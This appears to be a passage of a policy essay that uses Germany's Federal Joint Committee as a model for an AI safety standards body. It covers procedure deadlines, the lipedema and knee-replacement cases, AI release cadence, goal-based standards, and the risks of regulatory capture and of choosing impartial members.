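The assessment of a treatment starts with an application, which the voting associations or the patient organisations can submit. The plenary votes to open the procedure and usually adopts a timetable. The committee then announces the assessment and asks specialists for their views, according to the G-BA's *Ablauf Methodenbewertung* (2018), a flow chart of the process.

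A working group of association experts, patient representatives and committee staff examines the evidence, often after waiting for a report from IQWiG or IQTIG. It sends its draft to a subcommittee, which is chaired by an impartial member and has six members from each bench. The subcommittee sends the draft out for comment, holds a hearing and recommends a text to the plenary. After the plenary votes, the health ministry has two months to object.

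In 2019 the committee reopened the question of liposuction for stage III lipedema, the most advanced stage. The G-BA's *Zeitplan Liposuktion bei Lipödem in Stadium III* (2019) set these dates:

- 21 February: the plenary reopens the procedure
- until 15 April: the working group meets
- 23 May: the subcommittee sends out the draft, with comments due by 21 June
- 25 July: hearing
- 22 August: last discussion in the subcommittee
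- 19 September: vote in the plenary

The committee voted on the planned day, and the Federal Gazette published the accompanying quality rules on 6 December. The working group needed less than two months of this time, and much of the rest went to the comment period and waiting for the next meeting. When the committee returned to lipedema in 2025, it went from draft to vote in eight weeks. It received five comments, none of which changed the draft.

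An AI body with the same steps could therefore turn a finished draft into a binding rule in about four months, with two months for comments and votes and up to two for the supervising agency. Producing the draft takes longer, and the legal deadlines allow for that.

| Subject | Legal limit | What the committee has at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a newly recommended vaccine | 2 months | A finished recommendation from the vaccination commission |
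| Added benefit of a new drug | 6 months | The maker's dossier |
| Cancer screening that uses radiation | 18 months | A ministerial regulation that permits the radiation |
| Minimum volume | 2 years | Published studies and hospital data that someone still has to analyse |
| New method in doctors' practices | 2 years | An application |
| Method in hospitals | 3 years | An application |

Patients or hospitals may not notice a rule until some time after the vote. The committee voted for lung cancer screening of heavy smokers on 18 June 2025, eleven months after the ministerial regulation took effect, and screening started in April 2026. The committee gave hospitals four years to reach the full minimum volume for knee replacements.

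### What "96 percent on time" counts

The committee handled 605 procedures in 2025. In the conclusion of his annual report to parliament, Hecken wrote that it had completed 580 of them (almost 96 percent) on time. According to the tables in the same G-BA report, it completed only 324 on time. The other 256 of the 580 were still running and had not yet passed their time limit.

Counting unfinished procedures can raise the on-time rate, since one that opened last month can hardly be late. The effect is small here, because 324 of the 334 completed procedures, or 97 percent, met their deadline. The mix of procedures matters more, because the medicines subcommittee accounted for 224 of the 334 and many of its procedures are drug assessments with a six-month deadline. The 168 running procedures without a statutory deadline count as "on time" as long as they have taken less than three years.

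Nearly all the delays are in one place.

| | Quality assurance | All other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in 2025 | 40 | 294 |
| of these, late | 6 | 4 |
| Still running at the end of 2025 | 86 | 185 |
| of these, already overdue | 14 | 1 |

About 16 percent of the quality assurance procedures were late, against 1 percent of the rest. Twelve of the quality assurance procedures still running had a statutory deadline, and five had missed it. For an AI safety body, this would be the most worrying finding in the report, because quality assurance is the area closest to its own work. It covers minimum volumes, staffing rules and the measurement of how well hospitals treat patients.

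The figures also leave out some waiting, because suspended assessments don't count as overdue. The committee had suspended 14 assessments of treatments while studies ran, nine because of other people's studies and five because of trials it had ordered itself. One suspension runs until March 2029, and four of the listed end dates had already passed when the report came out.

Some delays have mundane causes. The committee adopted a directive on public quality reports two years after it was due, and then the ministry noticed that an essential annex was missing. Adding it took another year. Work on antibiotic prescribing by dentists stopped shortly before the end because the federal data protection commissioner had raised objections that only a change in the law could resolve. The minimum volumes for stomach cancer surgery and major liver surgery both missed the two-year limit, because the first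 needed more data analysis and the subcommittee gave it priority over the second.

### Eleven years for liposuction

In the lipedema case, the committee faced nearly everything that can slow it down, including a minister who tried to take the decision away from it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Patient organisations apply for an assessment |
| November 2015 | The committee's staff report on the existing studies |
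| July 2017 | The committee finds potential but no proof of benefit |
| January 2018 | It orders a trial |
| September 2019 | It approves temporary cover for stage III |
| February 2021 | The trial begins |
| February 2025 | The committee receives the first results |
| July 2025 | It approves cover for all stages |
| January 2026 | The wider cover begins |
| Early 2027 | Final report of the trial expected |

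The committee took only five months to decide once it had the results. Before that, it had spent three years reviewing weak studies and six months on the trial's design, and another three years passed before the trial began. In January 2019, a year after ordering the trial, the committee had not quite finished hiring the independent institution that would run it.

The trial could not have been very quick. According to the G-BA, 410 women took part at 11 centres. Before being randomly assigned to a group, they all had about seven months of compression and lymph drainage, so that both groups started from the same point. The surgery group then had up to four operations at least five weeks apart, followed by a year of observation. After that year, women in the other group could have surgery too, which ended the randomised comparison. The committee saw no reason to wait for the remaining data,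 because those data could no longer overturn the result.

In 2017 the patient representatives disagreed with the committee about whether more proof was needed. *Enttäuschung bei Lipödem-Betroffenen* (2017) expressed their disappointment, and the Patientenvertretung im G-BA's *11 Jahre* (2025) still mentions the disagreement. The trial proved the representatives right about the operation. But nobody knew that in 2017, and a committee that approved everything patients believed in would also approve operations that do not work. The trial's slow start is harder to defend than the decision to wait for more proof.

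#### The minister's attempt to take over

On 10 January 2019 it became known that Jens Spahn, then health minister, wanted to amend a bill on doctors' appointments so that the ministry could decide by regulation which treatments the funds must pay for. *Die Methode Jens Spahn*, a report by the public broadcaster ARD, quotes the draft, which did not require the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. Karl Lauterbach, the health expert of the coalition partner, objected that ministers would then decide on treatment and payment without any control.

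Hecken replied a day later in the G-BA's *BMG hätte bei Liposuktion längst handeln können* (2019). He called the proposal a step back into the medical Middle Ages and pointed out that the ministry could already have demanded a decision within six months. If the committee had missed that deadline, the funds would have had to pay for liposuction automatically. He thought the government had not wanted to take responsibility for the risks to patients.

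In a joint statement, *Gemeinsame Presseerklärung der organisierten Selbsthilfe von Frauen mit Lipödem* (2019), self-help groups welcomed the attention to lipedema, which by their count affects at least 3.8 million women in Germany, but refused to be used for political interests.

Protests from the self-governing associations and within the governing parties defeated the amendment, according to the AOK-Bundesverband's *Klinik kompakt* (2019), a newsletter from a large group of sickness funds. By the end of February, Spahn was trying again through a bill on a register of medical implants. This version gave the committee two years to assess a method, after which the ministry could decide with the Bundesrat's consent. The funds, which had an obvious interest in keeping their votes, opposed this as well. The two-year limit for methods in doctors' practices is now law, but the committee still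 makes the decisions.

Meanwhile, on 21 February 2019, the committee had reopened the assessment for stage III. Officially, it did so because of court rulings. In 2017 it had assumed that hospitals could offer liposuction outside the trial, but the DKG explains that the Federal Social Court had since largely removed this option. The minister's move six weeks earlier probably also contributed.

The committee then approved temporary cover within seven months, before the trial had enrolled any patients. It limited cover to patients at the most advanced stage, although the current medical guideline advises against using the stages to measure severity. A woman at stage II was not covered, even if she was in great pain. The temporary rule was still a reasonable compromise, because it helped some patients without making the trial pointless. A body setting AI safety standards could likewise issue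 a narrow, temporary rule within months, even when the final answer is years away.

### Knee replacements and schizophrenia

The minimum of 50 knee replacements a year dates from 2006. A court suspended it in 2011, the Federal Social Court upheld it in 2014, and it has applied again since January 2015, according to DocCheck's *Knie-TEP Quote vor Qualität*. The committee later considered whether the number was high enough and whether to set separate minimums for partial knee replacements and for repeat operations, in which surgeons replace or repair an artificial joint.

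On 2 September 2020 the subcommittee placed these three procedures last in its order of work. IQWiG received its first commission for a literature review in March 2021 and delivered a revised version, *Zusammenhang Leistungsmenge und Qualität bei Implantation von Knie-TEPs* (2023), in January 2023. The studies linked higher numbers of operations to lower mortality and fewer complications. But the subcommittee did not ask IQTIG to analyse German hospital data until September 2024, more than 19 months after IQWiG delivered the review. A month later the subcommittee commissioned IQWiG to update the review, which was less than two years old.

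IQWiG delivered the update on 6 June 2025, and IQTIG delivered its analysis on 30 June. The subcommittee asked for further additions in September, and IQWiG supplied them in October. The plenary adopted the stepwise increase to 150 operations a year on 18 December 2025, in the G-BA's *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Mindestmengenregelungen* (2025). This was more than five years after the subcommittee postponed the work.

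A minimum volume affects hospitals' income and how far patients travel, and the committee has lost court cases over minimums that lacked enough evidence, so some of the caution was justified. The queue and the 19-month gap were not due to caution, and they meant that part of the work had to be repeated, because literature reviews go out of date.

The delay has been worse for schizophrenia. A law required the committee to develop indicators for the quality of psychiatric care by 30 September 2019, and the committee chose schizophrenia as one subject. In March 2026 the schizophrenia indicators were still unfinished. The subcommittee had decided to wait for a new edition of the medical guideline on schizophrenia, which came out in October 2025. In December it asked IQTIG to update its recommendations, and it planned to resume discussions in mid-2026.

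Waiting for the guideline makes sense, since indicators based on outdated treatment would be useless. But the old edition expired only in March 2023, three and a half years after the legal deadline, so waiting for a new one cannot explain the early delay. The subject is also difficult, because the indicators have to work across hospitals and doctors' practices, for a disease that takes very different courses, and collecting the data must not overburden staff. Another quality project, on how hospitals discharge patients, began in 2018. After several years of development, the subcommittee concluded that documenting each case would take hospitals more effort than it was worth.

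AI safety has many subjects of this kind. A rule on how developers measure whether a model deceives its users needs definitions, test data and access to the developers' systems, and none of these would exist when the procedure opened. If the body also waited for researchers to agree on a method, it might wait as long as the committee has for the schizophrenia measures.

### A decision within days

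The committee can act fast in an emergency. In March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, it let doctors certify people with mild respiratory symptoms as unfit for work after a phone call. Patients could stay out of crowded waiting rooms, and employers still got their certificates. The committee set an end date for the exception.

On 17 April 2020 the committee decided to let the phone exception lapse two days later. Doctors and politicians protested, and within days the committee extended it to 4 May. It returned in later waves of the pandemic and eventually became permanent.

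The committee could act this quickly because the question was narrow, the rule put little burden on the parties and was easy to withdraw, and all sides wanted the same thing, at least in March. Its procedures also allow for urgency in other ways, for instance by letting a subcommittee open a procedure without waiting for the plenary.

An AI body could use the same approach when someone publishes a method that gets around the safeguards of most models. It could issue a 60-day rule requiring developers to block the method within days, and use that time to decide whether to keep the rule. A quick agreement would be unlikely if the only effective response was to take a model offline, because one side would lose a lot of money.

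### Why some procedures are fast

The best-organised example is the early benefit assessment of drugs. The G-BA's *Tagesordnung 58. Sitzung des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2026), the agenda for its 19 November session, lists a vote on a batch of assessments that began on 1 June 2026. Another batch began on 1 May and was on the agenda for 15 October. The committee planned to vote on both batches less than six months after they began.

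The deadlines are fixed, and everyone knows them in advance. The assessment must be published within three months, and the committee then has three more months to decide. At the end of 2025, none of the medicines subcommittee's 71 ongoing procedures with a statutory deadline was late.

The maker has also done most of the work before the six-month assessment begins, since its dossier rests on trials that took years. Makers can ask the committee beforehand which studies and comparisons it expects, and the committee held 269 such consultations in 2025. These take a lot of staff time but prevent some arguments during the assessment.

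The question is also narrow, since the committee only has to pick one of the fixed grades for each group of patients. Sometimes the law narrows it further. For reserve antibiotics, which doctors keep for infections that resist other drugs, the law treats the added benefit as proven, and the committee only sets conditions for their use.

The vaccine procedure works in a similar way, because the vaccination commission has already weighed the evidence.

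Quality assurance usually has none of these advantages. The committee must invent the measure, find the data, satisfy data protection law and get hospitals, doctors and insurers to accept the result. No manufacturer has a reason to speed up the process, and hospitals that expect bad figures have an incentive to delay it.

Bargaining also takes time, though the committee considers some of that time well spent. In his farewell interview with Presseagentur Gesundheit, Hecken complained that people always describe the committee as slowness incarnate, even though it now meets most of its deadlines, which parliament has shortened. He also said that self-governance would become absurd if the chair's vote settled every decision. A rule that both benches support is probably easier to enforce, so an AI body should not treat all negotiating time as wasted.

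Six months is also acceptable in the German system because patients can get a new drug before the committee votes. Hecken said that new drugs are on the German market after 56 days, and that a cancer patient with a year to live could only look at a drug that arrives in two years "from the grave".

### Twelve release dates in two years

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released new models on at least twelve occasions between December 2024 and early December 2026.

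| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only |
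| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The last two dates come from comparisons that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

A two-year procedure that opened in early December 2024 would end only now, after all twelve releases. On average, three releases occur during a six-month procedure. If the body had opened a six-month assessment of Claude Opus 4 on its release date, 22 May 2025, the deadline would have been 22 November. Anthropic had released three newer models by then, and it released a fourth two days later. An AI procedure that took as long as the committee's knee procedure and ended today would have begun more than a year before ChatGPT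 launched.

These counts overstate the problem somewhat, because some releases are small updates or cheaper versions that a body would not need to assess from scratch. In Germany, a drug gets a new assessment when regulators approve it for another disease, and a rare-disease drug gets one when its sales pass 30 million euros. An AI body could similarly define triggers for a new assessment, such as a clear jump in dangerous-capability test results, the ability to act alone for much longer, or a decision to let anyone download the weights.

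The number of releases also matters little for rules that do not concern a particular model. Rules on how a developer protects its weights from theft, whom it tells about an incident, and what rights an outside auditor has would be much the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2. A two-year procedure for such rules would be slow but workable.

Slow procedures do the most harm when a rule names specific tests. A list of tests that the body drew up in 2024 would include several that every leading model now passes, and it would miss abilities that nobody was worried about at the time. In the German system, delay matters less for a two-year minimum volume procedure because surgery changes slowly. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *G-BA leitet Mindestmengenverfahren für Chirurgie bei Ösophagusatresie ein* (2026) reported in August that the committee had opened a procedure for an operation on newborns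 whose oesophagus is not connected to the stomach, a birth defect that will be the same at the legal deadline in 2028.

### Rules that can outlast a model

One answer is to write a standard as a goal, which states what a developer must achieve and leaves the method open. For example, it could require that outside experts who know how the safeguards work cannot get usable instructions for making a listed pathogen, even after 100 hours of trying. A rule requiring a particular type of filter on the model's answers would be easier to check, but would become useless once attackers learned to get past that filter.

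Setting goals rather than methods also has drawbacks. Developers who choose their own method will often want to choose how to prove that it works, and small companies may prefer to be told exactly what to do. German law sets a goal by promising "adequate" care, and Germany needed a committee to make it concrete. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards for much of its detail, and those standards are behind schedule. A body could reduce these problems by publishing, next to each goal, one method that it accepts as sufficient. Developers could use another method if they showed that it works at least as well.

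Each drug assessment by the German committee amends an annex to its directive on medicines, while the directive's general rules stay mostly the same. An AI body could likewise adopt goals through the full procedure and keep tests and pass marks in an annex. A public AI safety institute would propose changes to the annex, and the body would have two months to accept them or explain publicly why not, as the German committee does with vaccine recommendations.

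| What the body decides | How fast the content ages | Suitable procedure | German model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, security of weights, reporting duties | Years | Full procedure, at most two years | Minimum volumes |
| Tests and pass marks | Months | Institute proposes, body votes within two months | Vaccines |
| Whether a particular model passes | Weeks | Developer's dossier, short fixed clock | New drugs |
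| Response to a newly discovered attack | Days | Emergency rule with an end date | Sick notes by phone |

The third row departs furthest from the German model. Six months would be acceptable for ordinary models, which developers could sell during the assessment. It would be a heavy burden for the most dangerous models, which would have to wait for the result, and the developer would have newer models ready before the first one passed. A deadline of perhaps six to eight weeks seems more realistic, if the developer has given the institute access before the dossier arrives. Much of the dossier would already exist, because developers publish long reports on their own tests with most major releases.

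The statute would also have to settle what happens if the body misses its deadline. Under the six-month remedy that Hecken described, the treatment becomes a benefit if the committee does not decide in time. For AI models, automatic approval would let the developer of a dangerous model gain from delay, and automatic refusal would let rival developers with seats on the body gain from it. The decision should therefore pass to the supervising agency, which has no commercial stake in the outcome.

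Interim rules can apply until a full standard exists. The stage III rule for lipedema was set to expire on 31 December 2024 to give the trial time to finish. The data were not ready, so the committee extended the rule by a year. It replaced the rule with permanent cover before the extension ran out. The end date forced the committee to return to the subject, though it did not make the evidence arrive any sooner.

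For AI, the effect of an end date depends on what would lapse. Developers will push for a decision when an exception is about to lapse, because they would otherwise have to go back to the stricter rule, but when a safeguard is about to lapse they only have to wait. Exceptions should therefore expire by default, while safeguards should have a review date and stay in force until the body votes to change them. This could leave some obsolete safeguards in force, since loosening a rule would take nine votes. But developers and their customers would both object to a safeguard that costs money and protects nobody, and together they would have ten votes.

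## Capture and deadlock

A body built on the German model can fail in four ways. One bench may dominate the other. The two benches may agree at the expense of people neither represents. Companies may put pressure on the experts or the ministry instead of on the voting members. Or the benches may block each other, so that no rule is adopted. The first three are forms of capture. Some protections against them make deadlock more likely, because every veto that shields a minority also gives someone a way to stop a rule.

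### Why small groups get their way

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want. The state can keep newcomers out of a market, hold back substitute products and support prices, and firms give politicians votes and money in return. For example, he found that in the 1930s, American states where farmers ran many trucks tended to set higher truck weight limits.

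Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who each lose only a little from a lax rule put up so little resistance. Suppose such a rule saves five AI developers 100 million euros a year in total and costs 50 million users two euros each. Each developer gains 20 million euros and can easily pay for lawyers. No user will spend an afternoon on two euros, and each would benefit anyway if somebody else did the work. So the developers organise and the users don't, although each group has 100 million euros at stake.

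German law solves Olson's free-rider problem for the insurers by requiring every sickness fund to belong to the national association, so no fund can leave the work to the others. Groups that the law did not organise still face this problem.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people call almost any regulation they dislike "captured". They want evidence that a rule departs from the public interest and that the industry intended this. Little of the German evidence meets that standard, and most of it concerns who won or lost a dispute.

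In AI, capture could also make rules too strict. Expensive tests would be a minor cost for the largest developers but could shut out a small company or a university. Payers who care about safety might gladly vote for them. For each test, a member of the body should have to show that it finds dangers a cheaper one misses.

### Does one bench dominate?

Brechtel calculates that the insurers hold half of the voting power on the German committee, and he calls them a veto player that can block any coalition against them. This is true only if the impartial members are left out, because the providers can outvote the insurers with the support of two impartial members.

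Calculated voting power is also a poor guide to how members actually vote. The insurers' association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2013), published a percentage breakdown of the committee's 225 decisions from 2012, from which the numbers can be calculated.

| How the committee decided in 2012 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimously | 203 | 90.2% |
| By majority, against one bench | 10 | 4.4% |
| By the chair's casting vote | 5 | 2.2% |
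| By some other majority | 7 | 3.1% |

Neither bench can outvote the other without impartial votes, so those votes settled the ten decisions made against one bench as well as the five in which the chair's vote tipped the balance. Impartial votes were therefore decisive in at least 15 cases (about 7 percent) and at most 22 (10 percent). The three impartial members together have 43 percent of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, although their votes were rarely decisive.

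The insurers' association published these figures to defend self-governance after a public quarrel over doctors' fees had damaged its reputation. They cover a single year and do not show which bench lost the ten votes. They also count a small change to a list of medicines the same as a rule that closes hospital departments. Still, if either the insurers or the providers had regularly overruled the other, far more than ten decisions would have gone against one bench.

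Providers have also lost income with some consent from their own side. By early 2017 the committee had ended payment for several keyhole procedures for worn knee joints, such as rinsing the joint and smoothing the cartilage, because it found no evidence that they helped (G-BA, *Bilanz zur 100. Sitzung der laufenden Amtsperiode*, 2017). Surgeons perform these procedures in both hospitals and practices, so the exclusion should have needed nine votes, at least one of which must have come from the providers.

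The G-BA claims in a brochure (2025) that no single interest can impose its will on the committee. The 2012 figures are consistent with that, but this is partly because German insurers can check what the other side tells them. They get a bill for every hospital stay, and they pay for a medical service whose doctors examine disputed cases.

AI customers have nothing comparable. A bank can see how a model answers the bank's questions, but not the training data, the internal tests, or the results the developer chose not to publish. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner described a related problem, that companies can supply a regulator with so much technical material that only they have the resources to follow the discussion. Five votes on each side would not prevent this. The payer bench would also need its own engineers and a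 right to order tests from a public institute without the developers' agreement. Otherwise, the payers would not know what to contest, and the developers could dominate without winning a contested vote.

### Agreement at the expense of others

A unanimous vote can mean that the evidence was clear, that both sides compromised, or that they shifted the burden to a third party. It can also mean that one bench gave in because it already knew how the impartial members would vote. The vote count doesn't show which of these happened, so it helps to ask the people who had no vote.

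Nurses have complained most loudly. In 2022 the government had promised to give them and other health professions more of a say. Josef Hecken, then the committee's chair, told a conference that they should join the discussion but on no account get a vote, because the committee might turn into a kind of pupils' council. Hamann (2022) collected the reactions in *Keine Stimme für die Pflege*. Christine Vogler, president of the German Nursing Council, called the comparison discriminatory and demeaning. The federal association of nursing managers demanded a vote. Markus Mai, who led the chamber of nurses in Rhineland-Palatinate, accused the committee of endangering care to serve particular interests. He objected that its rules kept nurses with the new general training out of some children's wards, and that the hospital federation could set the principles for nurses' further training.

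In an interview with Hamann, Hecken gave two reasons against giving nurses a vote. The committee needs clear majorities to decide quickly, and it is not obvious who could vote on behalf of "the" nurses. Most of the relevant rules concern staffing and qualifications in intensive care, where specialist societies know more than the broad Nursing Council.

The first reason is weak because the committee already divides the five provider votes differently for each subject, and the legislature could give nurses one or two of them on staffing rules without changing the total. The hospitals would lose those votes, which may be the real obstacle. The second reason is better, and the dispute supports it. While Mai was attacking the training requirements for children's wards, Hecken was suing the health ministry to keep extra qualifications for nurses in the intensive care of newborns and in children's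 heart surgery and cancer care. He said he sued out of respect for the nurses' work. So a nurse with a vote might have voted either way.

Mai did not think that a single vote would help much, and wanted a complete restructuring that would make quality as important as economic interests. Adding participants also makes the committee's work harder. In 2017 the G-BA looked back on several reforms that had brought in new groups and changed voting rights, and found that its deliberations had become more laborious and in part longer, though it considered the extra effort worthwhile.

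Midwives have a similar complaint. A committee directive sets out the check-ups during pregnancy. Midwives may carry out many of these themselves, but only doctors, hospitals and insurers vote on the directive.

Patients' influence is harder to judge because good measurements are scarce. Their application started the assessment that ended in cover for liposuction, but the voting members had overruled them on the same subject eight years earlier. BAG Selbsthilfe warned in 2023 that the volunteers who represent patients had reached their limits. In *Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making*, a survey about rehabilitation, patients and citizens said they would like to take part in such decisions.

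In his farewell interview with Presseagentur Gesundheit, Hecken named the patient representatives as his favourite lobby group. But according to Scrip's *No room for 'biased' patients and doctors in Germany's AMNOG system*, he had also argued that patient organisations and medical societies were not impartial or expert enough for a larger role in drug assessments. That standard of impartiality would also exclude the hospitals and the insurers.

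For AI, the closest counterpart to the nurses is the safety staff inside the companies. They do much of the work that a standard would govern, but their employer has the vote and may disagree with them. They may also not be free to say so. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after protests. The founding statute should void such promises for anyone who gives evidence to the body, and let employees submit evidence without going through their company.

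Unanimity would also be less reassuring on an AI body, because the people at risk may belong to neither bench. The statute should therefore require the body to publish each member's vote and the written objections of those who have no vote. Researchers could then check whether these objections ever change a draft, which they can't do with the German percentages.

### Pressure on the experts

Drug makers have no seat on the German committee, so to change its decisions they have to persuade someone else. An obvious target is the institute that reviews the studies.

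Peter Sawicki, a diabetes specialist, led IQWiG from its foundation in 2004. The institute found no added benefit for people with type 2 diabetes in fast-acting insulin analogues, a newer form of insulin. In 2006 the committee stopped the funds from paying for them as long as they cost more than ordinary insulin. Manufacturers and many diabetes patients protested.

In autumn 2009 a coalition of Christian Democrats and the pro-business Free Democrats took office, having agreed to review the institute's work and make its decisions more acceptable to patients, providers and manufacturers. In January 2010 the board of the foundation that runs the institute decided not to renew Sawicki's contract, which ended that August. The board consists of representatives of the insurers, doctors and hospitals, the ministry and the committee.

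The official reason was that auditors had found irregularities in how Sawicki accounted for company cars and other expenses. The board maintained that the decision had nothing to do with his scientific work. His supporters thought the expenses were a pretext, and that the associations on the board had gone along with a new government and a drug industry that wanted to get rid of a critic.

Each version has some support. In *Gesunder Zweifel*, a sympathetic book about Sawicki, Sieber concedes that he disliked bureaucratic procedures and tried for a long time to avoid having a managing director of equal rank. He told her that he cared about content because only content can be refuted. Someone with that attitude may well keep careless accounts. She also mentions that his undiplomatic manner had made him enemies. On the other side, the coalition had announced that it wanted manufacturers to be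 happier with the institute, and a board that valued its director could have reprimanded him and kept him.

Later events do not fit the idea of a successful capture very well. Sawicki's successor, Jürgen Windeler, came from the insurers' medical advisory service and held much the same views about evidence. A year later the same coalition put the institute at the centre of the new drug assessments. If the aim was to soften the institute's judgments, it failed. But every later director knew that the institute's critics could use an irregular expense claim against them.

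An interest group can also influence the evidence without removing anybody. In *The Politics of Evidence Use in Health Policy Making in Germany*, Ettelt (2016) studied the minimum volumes and concluded that both the associations and the committee itself used scientific evidence strategically at several stages. This is less worrying when opposing sides each look for studies that help their case, because together they will find most of the relevant ones. It becomes a problem if only one side can afford to look, or if one side owns all the data.

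Both conditions would apply to AI, and politicians can also easily influence the institutes that test models. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. A statute could protect the testing institute better than Germany protected IQWiG. The director could serve a single long term, so there would be no renewal to withhold, and the board could dismiss the director only for serious misconduct, subject to court review. Benches that the institute's findings may hurt should not sit on its board. The German associations did, which made the board's 2010 decision look suspicious even if its reasons were sound.

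Sawicki's case also suggests that the institute should have a strong administrative head from the beginning, so that its scientific head is never responsible for administrative matters such as signing for a car.

### The doctors' association and the 2017 law

In the 2010s, the leaders of the KBV, the national association of office-based doctors, drifted far from its members. Capture theory usually overlooks such splits because it treats an association as if it had one will.

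Andreas Köhler, the longtime head of the KBV, resigned in 2014 for health reasons. Questions then came up about his pay and pension arrangements, and about large loans the association had given to a property company whose Berlin buildings it rented. The health ministry, which supervises the KBV, considered several of these arrangements unlawful and brought in the public prosecutor. Meanwhile, family doctors and specialists within the association were fighting each other, and the two members of its new board hardly cooperated.

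In spring 2016 the health minister, Hermann Gröhe, threatened to put a state commissioner in charge of the association unless its delegates acted to recover the money. They voted as he demanded, but appointing a commissioner was the only strong measure he had, and it would have ended the doctors' self-governance, at least for a time.

The government then proposed a law to give the ministry more precise instruments. According to its title in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (2017), the law was meant both to improve the associations' capacity to act and to strengthen supervision over them. The health committee held a public hearing on 16 January 2017, and the law took effect that March. It requires internal controls and fuller reports to the delegates, who can also inspect more documents. The ministry can send a person into an association to deal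 with a particular problem without taking over the whole association. The KBV had to add a third board member who belongs to neither the family doctors nor the specialists.

The law also applies to the insurers and dentists, though the scandal arose in another association. The associations blocked the plan to have the ministry review the content of rules. But the affair shows how a failure in one association can weaken all of them, by giving a ministry that has wanted more control for years a good argument for it.

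An AI body would be more exposed to weak internal supervision than the German one. Its associations would be new, and the developers' association might have five or six members that matter. The KBV at least had delegates who could be made to vote against their former chair. In an association of five companies, the same executives would lead and supervise it. An AI statute should therefore include the 2017 rules on audits, reporting and a limited form of intervention from the start, and require that people from outside the industry sit on the association's audit committee.

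### Choosing the impartial members

The three impartial members are the main protection against a dominant bench. The insurers' and providers' associations must agree on the candidates. If they can't, the health ministry appoints the members, according to the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Zusammensetzung des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2017). This encourages agreement, since each side has to compare the other's candidate with whomever the minister might choose. Parliament's health committee can reject a candidate by a two-thirds majority if it doubts the person's independence.

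The health committee used this power on 28 June 2017, when it unanimously rejected two men, according to djb's *Frauenverbände fordern eine stärkere Beteiligung von Frauen und ärztlichem Sachverstand* (2017). One was Uwe Deh, a former manager of the AOK, a large group of sickness funds. The other was Lars Lindemann, a Free Democrat politician who had also worked for an association of medical specialists. The members of parliament did not object to Hecken.

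EbM-Netzwerk (2017), a network for evidence-based medicine, thought the politicians who rejected the candidates feared their ties to interest groups. The djb, an association of women lawyers, welcomed the rejection partly because the proposal would have replaced Regina Klakow-Franck, a gynaecologist, with a male lawyer. The doctors', dentists' and hospital associations were angry, and insisted in their joint statement, KBV, KZBV und DKG's *Ablehnung des Personalvorschlags nicht nachvollziehbar und enttäuschend* (2017), that nobody disputed the candidates' qualifications and that the vote called self-governance into question.

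The associations also pointed out that their proposal had been unanimous. That is a poor argument, because one candidate came from the insurers' side and the other from the providers', which looks like a deal that gave each side an impartial member it could accept. If each bench could then count on the vote of one of them, the committee would split into two groups of six, and the chair alone would decide every dispute. The chair's share of the power on the Banzhaf index would rise from one seventh to one third, and the other two impartial members would only add votes to the benches. After the rejection, the associations' new nominees included Monika Lelgemann, a doctor trained in evidence-based medicine.

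The safeguard is weaker when the governing parties like the candidate. In June 2026 the health committee had to consider Sonja Optendrenk, an economist the associations had chosen to succeed Hecken. The Greens and the Left asked to question her in a closed hearing, which the law allows but does not require. The parties' spokespersons turned the request down, according to participants cited in *Gesundheitsausschuss will neue G-BA-Unparteiische Optendrenk bestätigen* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026). She took office on 1 July. There was no particular reason to doubt her independence, but a hearing would have let the committee examine it.

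Impartial members have usually worked in the health system before their appointment. Hecken's predecessor, Rainer Hess, had been chief executive of the KBV. Hecken himself had been a state health minister and then a state secretary in a federal ministry, according to DKG's *Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss verabschiedet Josef Hecken* (2026). Klakow-Franck was deputy head of the German Medical Association's office when she was appointed in 2012 (G-BA (2012)). The law now bars anyone who worked for one of the voting associations or their members in the previous year from becoming an impartial member. This rule would not cover a case like Klakow-Franck's, because the Medical Association has no vote on the committee.

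In AI the same problem is worse, because the people who understand the most capable models have mostly worked for the few companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. This doesn't imply that they were biased, and the institutes would have been much less useful without such people.

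A one-year ban does little harm in German health care because a hospital manager's knowledge is still good after a year, but an AI researcher's knowledge may not be. It would be better for the AI body to let people come straight from a developer but require them to sell their shares in it. A shareholder whose wealth depends on one company's next release has a stronger conflict of interest than anybody in the German system, where sickness funds and doctors' associations have no shares. Impartial members should instead be barred from joining a developer for perhaps two years after they leave the body, which would have to pay them during that time.

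Parliament's right to reject nominees would transfer well to AI, with one change. A quarter of the parliamentary committee's members should be able to force a public hearing, because a government seeking good relations with the AI industry may not want one.

### Open votes and closed drafting

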